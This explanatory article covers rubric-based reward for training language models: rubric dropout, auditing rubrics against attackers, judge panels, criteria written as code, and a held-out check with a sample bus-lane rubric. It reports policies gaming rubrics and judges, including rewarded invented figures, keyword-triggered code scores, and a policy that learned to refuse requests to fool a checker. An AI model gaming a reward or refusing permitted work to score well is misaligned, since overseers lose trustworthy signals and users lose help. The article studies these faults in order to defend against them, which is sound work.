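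In a comparison of rubrics from six methods, none was best on every measure. The method with the highest agreement between judges wasn't the hardest to fool, since judges can apply a bad criterion consistently. For example, if a shop allows returns for 30 days, a judge told only to look for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer may reward one that invents a 60-day limit.

The audit leads to two kinds of repair. The first drops criteria that don't favor the answers people prefer, which raised a judge's accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. The second rewrites criteria that the attacker has beaten, using a fixed set of edits. The edits include naming something that earns no credit, capping the score of answers with a certain fault, and stating that strengths elsewhere can't make up for that fault. The rate of successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed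 (alpha went from 0.531 to 0.519).

### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric unchanged but scores drafts at each training step on a new random selection of its criteria. With a dropout rate of 50%, about half the criteria count at each step, and never fewer than three. All drafts for a prompt are scored on the same criteria at a given step, so their scores remain comparable.

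Suppose two drafts each lead the rest by 4 points on the full rubric. One gets its lead from a single criterion worth 4 points, and the other from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an even chance of counting, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead disappears half the time, and the second only one time in 16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives training a less steady signal than a broad improvement does. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

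GPT-4o-mini was the judge used to train the Qwen3 policies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a stronger judge used outside training. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Policy size | Test | No dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
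| 4 billion | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains are 3.0 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7.0 on ResearchQA. The researchers recommend dropout rates of 30% to 50%, and a 60% rate scored slightly below no dropout in their medical test.

Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The researchers did repeat the 50% dropout run for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2. That is no better than the run without dropout, so the largest gain on HealthBench-Hard disappeared on repetition. The gains on ResearchQA are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three sizes.

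Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. On ResearchQA, the largest policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with a dropout rate of 50%, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropout also can't add content that a policy almost never writes. By the end of training, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies met less than 1% of ResearchQA's citation criteria, with or without dropout.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout*, a variant in the same paper, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, where comparing the first run of each method instead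 would put Block Dropout 1.1 points behind.

### Rubrics that change during training

Other methods write new criteria as the policy changes, whereas dropout only hides existing ones. Online rubric elicitation derives criteria from pairwise comparisons of answers, so a fault that first appears midway through training can become a criterion. DynamicRubric develops the evaluator alongside the policy. Meta Policy Optimization (MPO) has another model revise the judge's instructions during training.

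Rubric-ARM, a related method, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write rubrics. In Yang and colleagues' test on paired answers, its 8-billion-parameter version reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% from prompting Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a rubric. The models differ in size, and the test didn't measure how reliable either model's rubrics would remain in training.

Yang and colleagues object that methods like online elicitation learn from the available answers, which may not include any that exploit the rubric. A changing rubric also makes progress hard to measure. If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while the criteria change, a developer needs a fixed test to tell whether the policy improved or the rubric became easier.

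### Panels, separate calls and opened sources

A panel of judges from different model families can catch one judge's mistakes if the others don't share them. Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes 20% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 4% of met ones. If their errors are independent and a criterion passes only when all three judges pass it, the panel wrongly passes 0.8% of unmet criteria but wrongly fails 11.5% of met ones. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the panel is no more accurate than one judge and costs three times as much.

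A panel's voting rule can change its result a great deal. All three models that checked Qin and colleagues' attacks flagged the same 15 answers, and two of them flagged many more. The measured success rate would therefore be 33% if the panel had to be unanimous and at least 76% if a single flag were enough.

A panel of judges can't fix a bad rubric either, because if the rubric gives points for "0.0%", every judge that follows it will award them. Qin and colleagues tried three Claude models as the judge in 60 cases, and changing the model never changed the verdict on whether an attack had succeeded. However, only 10 of the cases contained a certificate violation, and all three judges were from the same model family.

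A judge can also give all the scores in one call or score each axis in a separate call. Separate calls remove only one source of the halo effect, and the number of calls grows with the number of criteria. The medical rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* average about 30 criteria, and the policy writes 16 answers per prompt. Scoring each answer in one call takes 16 calls per prompt, while a separate call for each criterion would take about 480. Three axes would take only 48, so separate calls are much more practical for a short rubric. The test for a halo effect, changing one fault and seeing which scores move, would show whether the extra calls are worthwhile.

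A judge that opens the sources can catch a false figure that no panel could find from the text alone, and InspireDebate provides some evidence that such checks help in training. The judge has to check both what the source says and whether the answer's conclusion follows from it. In Qin and colleagues' design, the judge had the evidence packet when scoring answers but still gave the unsupported 0.0% full marks because the rubric allowed it.

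### Criteria written as code

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) replaces the language model judge with Python programs. A language model writes one short program for each criterion, and the program then scores every text. Anyone can read the rules, and the same text always gets the same score. The fastest programs took about 0.009 seconds per comparison, compared with 1.7 seconds for a language model judge.

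One of the published programs, written by GPT-5.5, scores cogency, or whether the premises support the conclusion. It awards up to 10 points:

- 1 for having at least 40 words
- 2 for a sign of a conclusion, such as "therefore" or "should"
- up to 2 for words that suggest premises, such as "because", "reason" or "study"
- up to 2 for connectives
- 1 for a sign of evidence, such as "study" or "data"
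- 1 for a sign of an objection, such as "but" or "however"
- 1 for sharing enough words with the question

Despite its faults, the bus-lane passage gets 9 out of 10 if the question is "Should the city build more bus lanes?" The program gives one of those points for the connective "so", which it finds inside the words "some" and "reason". Adding "therefore" to the last sentence would raise the score to 10, but correcting Hartley's figure would not change it. The measured answer, which recommends a six-month trial on Station Road, gets at most 3 because it is short, doesn't use the word "study" and shares too few words with the question.

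Programs like this still often agree with people. On 94 pairs of arguments from Wachsmuth's corpus, GPT-5.5's plain code for 14 dimensions picked the argument people preferred 81% of the time. The best of nine versions, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to text-analysis tools, reached 91%. In ordinary debate posts, people who write "because" and "however" may well tend to argue better, and length alone predicts the human scores in that corpus fairly well.

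The nine versions ranged from 67% to 91%, so the best figure is partly a result of choosing the best version after seeing the results. Dhole and colleagues also warn that the language models may have seen the corpus in training, and that a policy could learn to trigger the checks without meeting their purpose. A policy trained against the cogency program would only have to learn to use a few words. Code is better suited to criteria about form, such as whether a report has a list of sources.

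### Separate criteria or one overall verdict

Scoring criteria separately, or decomposed scoring, shows where an argument fails and allows a minimum score on citation accuracy. But it misses any fault that nobody listed, and adding up the scores can hide the faults it does find. An overall, or holistic, verdict can take account of unlisted faults and of how the parts fit together. One example is the panel that preferred the untrained medical model when it judged without rubrics. But an overall verdict doesn't show what drove it, so a judge's bias toward headings can outweigh a false figure without anyone noticing.

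Dhole and colleagues provide a partial comparison on the same 94 pairs of arguments:

| Method | Model doing the scoring | Preferred argument picked |
|---|---|---|
| One overall choice, no rubric | GPT-5.5 | 90% |
| 14 criteria, yes or no | Qwen3-30B | 76% |
| 14 criteria, 1 to 10 | Qwen3-30B | 81% |
| 14 criteria, yes or no | Qwen3-14B | 65% |
| 14 criteria, 1 to 10 | Qwen3-14B | 90% |
| 14 criteria as code, best version | None | 91% |

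GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model than Qwen3-30B, which may explain why overall judgement does better in the first two rows. The smaller Qwen3-14B matched GPT-5.5 by scoring each criterion from 1 to 10. The difference between 90% and 91% is a single pair.

Switching from yes/no to 1–10 scores raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 25 points. The yes/no verdicts produced 17 ties, which counted as errors, but even with all of those right, accuracy would have reached only 83%. Yes/no criteria may be too coarse for comparing two ordinary arguments, although they are easier to check one at a time.

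On the two other benchmarks, GPT-5.5's overall choice was right 64% of the time for medical answers and 79% for general helpfulness. Qwen3-30B's yes/no criteria were right 52% and 62% of the time, and the best code was right 53% and 75% of the time. The models differ here too, so these results don't settle the question.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a fairer comparison. In its medical training runs, having a judge give one overall score based on a checklist did less damage than using a weighted sum of the checklist's criteria. The judge giving the overall score still saw the criteria, so the result is stronger evidence against the weighted sum than against using criteria at all.

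Scoring on separate axes and giving an overall verdict produce different errors, so it makes sense to use both. Separate axes are better for training and diagnosis because a developer can see which score is rising. An overall verdict is more useful for checking whether the axes have left something out.

### A check kept out of training

That check's verdicts must stay out of the reward, or the policy will learn to satisfy it too. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* is an example of such a check. It costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so it is too expensive to run on every draft, but it can be run on a sample every 20 steps.

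A developer can also use such a check to decide when to stop training. In these runs, stopping at the peak gave better scores than training longer with dropout. Without dropout, the largest policy peaked at 67.5 on ResearchQA and averaged 50.4 late in training. Dropout raised the late average only to 57.4. On HealthBench-Hard, the peak without dropout was 31.2, and the late average with dropout was 30.1. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

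Picking the best of 30 checkpoints is a mild form of optimization, so the winning score will be slightly too high. A developer should therefore reserve some prompts and raters for a single final test. A model used as the check can also be fooled, as one was by the policy that learned to refuse requests, so people should read some of the drafts themselves.

### A rubric for the three faults

The following rubric applies these findings to arguments about bus lanes. It is a starting point, and several people would need to score the same drafts with it before anyone used it to train a model. Higher scores are better on every axis.

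| Axis | Unit scored | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | Each factual claim that the conclusion depends on | There is no source, or the source contradicts or doesn't contain the claim | The source supports only a weaker or narrower claim | The source supports the whole claim, including figures and conditions |
| Evasion | The question asked, each objection the writer raises, and two objections listed in advance | No reply, or a reply about something else | A reply to part of it, or a reply without a reason | A full reply with a reason, or an admission that limits the conclusion |
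| Overclaiming | The conclusion, wherever it appears | Goes beyond the evidence in two or more of strength, scope and certainty | Goes beyond it in one | Stays within it in all three |

The two objections listed in advance are that shops will lose parking and that Mill Road may not be typical. Listing them stops a writer from leaving out hard objections. The list also includes the question itself, so that a vague answer scores badly for evasion.

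Each axis gets the score of its worst unit. With an average, a policy could offset one false figure with ten accurate but trivial citations. But a longer argument has more chances to fail, so this rule suits short arguments better than long reports. A three-level scale can separate a partial answer from a full one and is short enough to describe clearly.

The total is the sum of the three scores, except that a draft scoring 0 for citation accuracy gets 0 overall. Citation accuracy has this rule because a false figure can mislead a reader however good the rest of the draft is, and because it is the axis on which a judge can most easily check its verdict against a record. A draft without any evidence also gets 0, so a policy can't avoid the rule by leaving out citations. If the judge can't open a source, the draft goes to a person or stays out of training. The other two axes have no such rule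 because their scores depend more on judgement, and each extra rule would reject more good drafts by mistake.

Consider this draft:

Hartley's 2019 study found that buses on Mill Road took 13 per cent less time in the morning peak after the lane opened. One road may not be typical, so the city should try a lane on Station Road for six months before deciding on others. Nobody has measured what the lost parking costs the shops, and the trial should do that too.

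| Draft | Citation accuracy | Evasion | Overclaiming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bus-lane passage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original with the figure corrected to 13 per cent in the morning peak | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| New draft | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The judge scores each axis in a separate call and receives only the material relevant to that axis, such as the claim and the opened source when scoring citation accuracy. It must also quote the words that justify the score, which makes it harder to credit something the writer only implied.

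Before training, the developer should have a strong model try to write faulty drafts that score 5 or 6, then revise any wording in the criteria that allows those scores. The revisions should be short. Roy and colleagues limit each revised criterion to 150 words, with at most two clauses meant to prevent gaming.

Every 50 steps during training, a judge from another developer that hasn't seen the rubric compares 200 new drafts with the starting policy's drafts. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, small enough to detect a serious decline. People also read 30 of the new drafts alongside their sources. Half of these are chosen at random, to show what the policy usually writes, and half are the highest-scoring, where undeserved credit is most likely. If the rubric's scores rise while either the judge or the human readers start to prefer the starting policy's drafts,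 the developer should stop the run and find out what the policy has learned.
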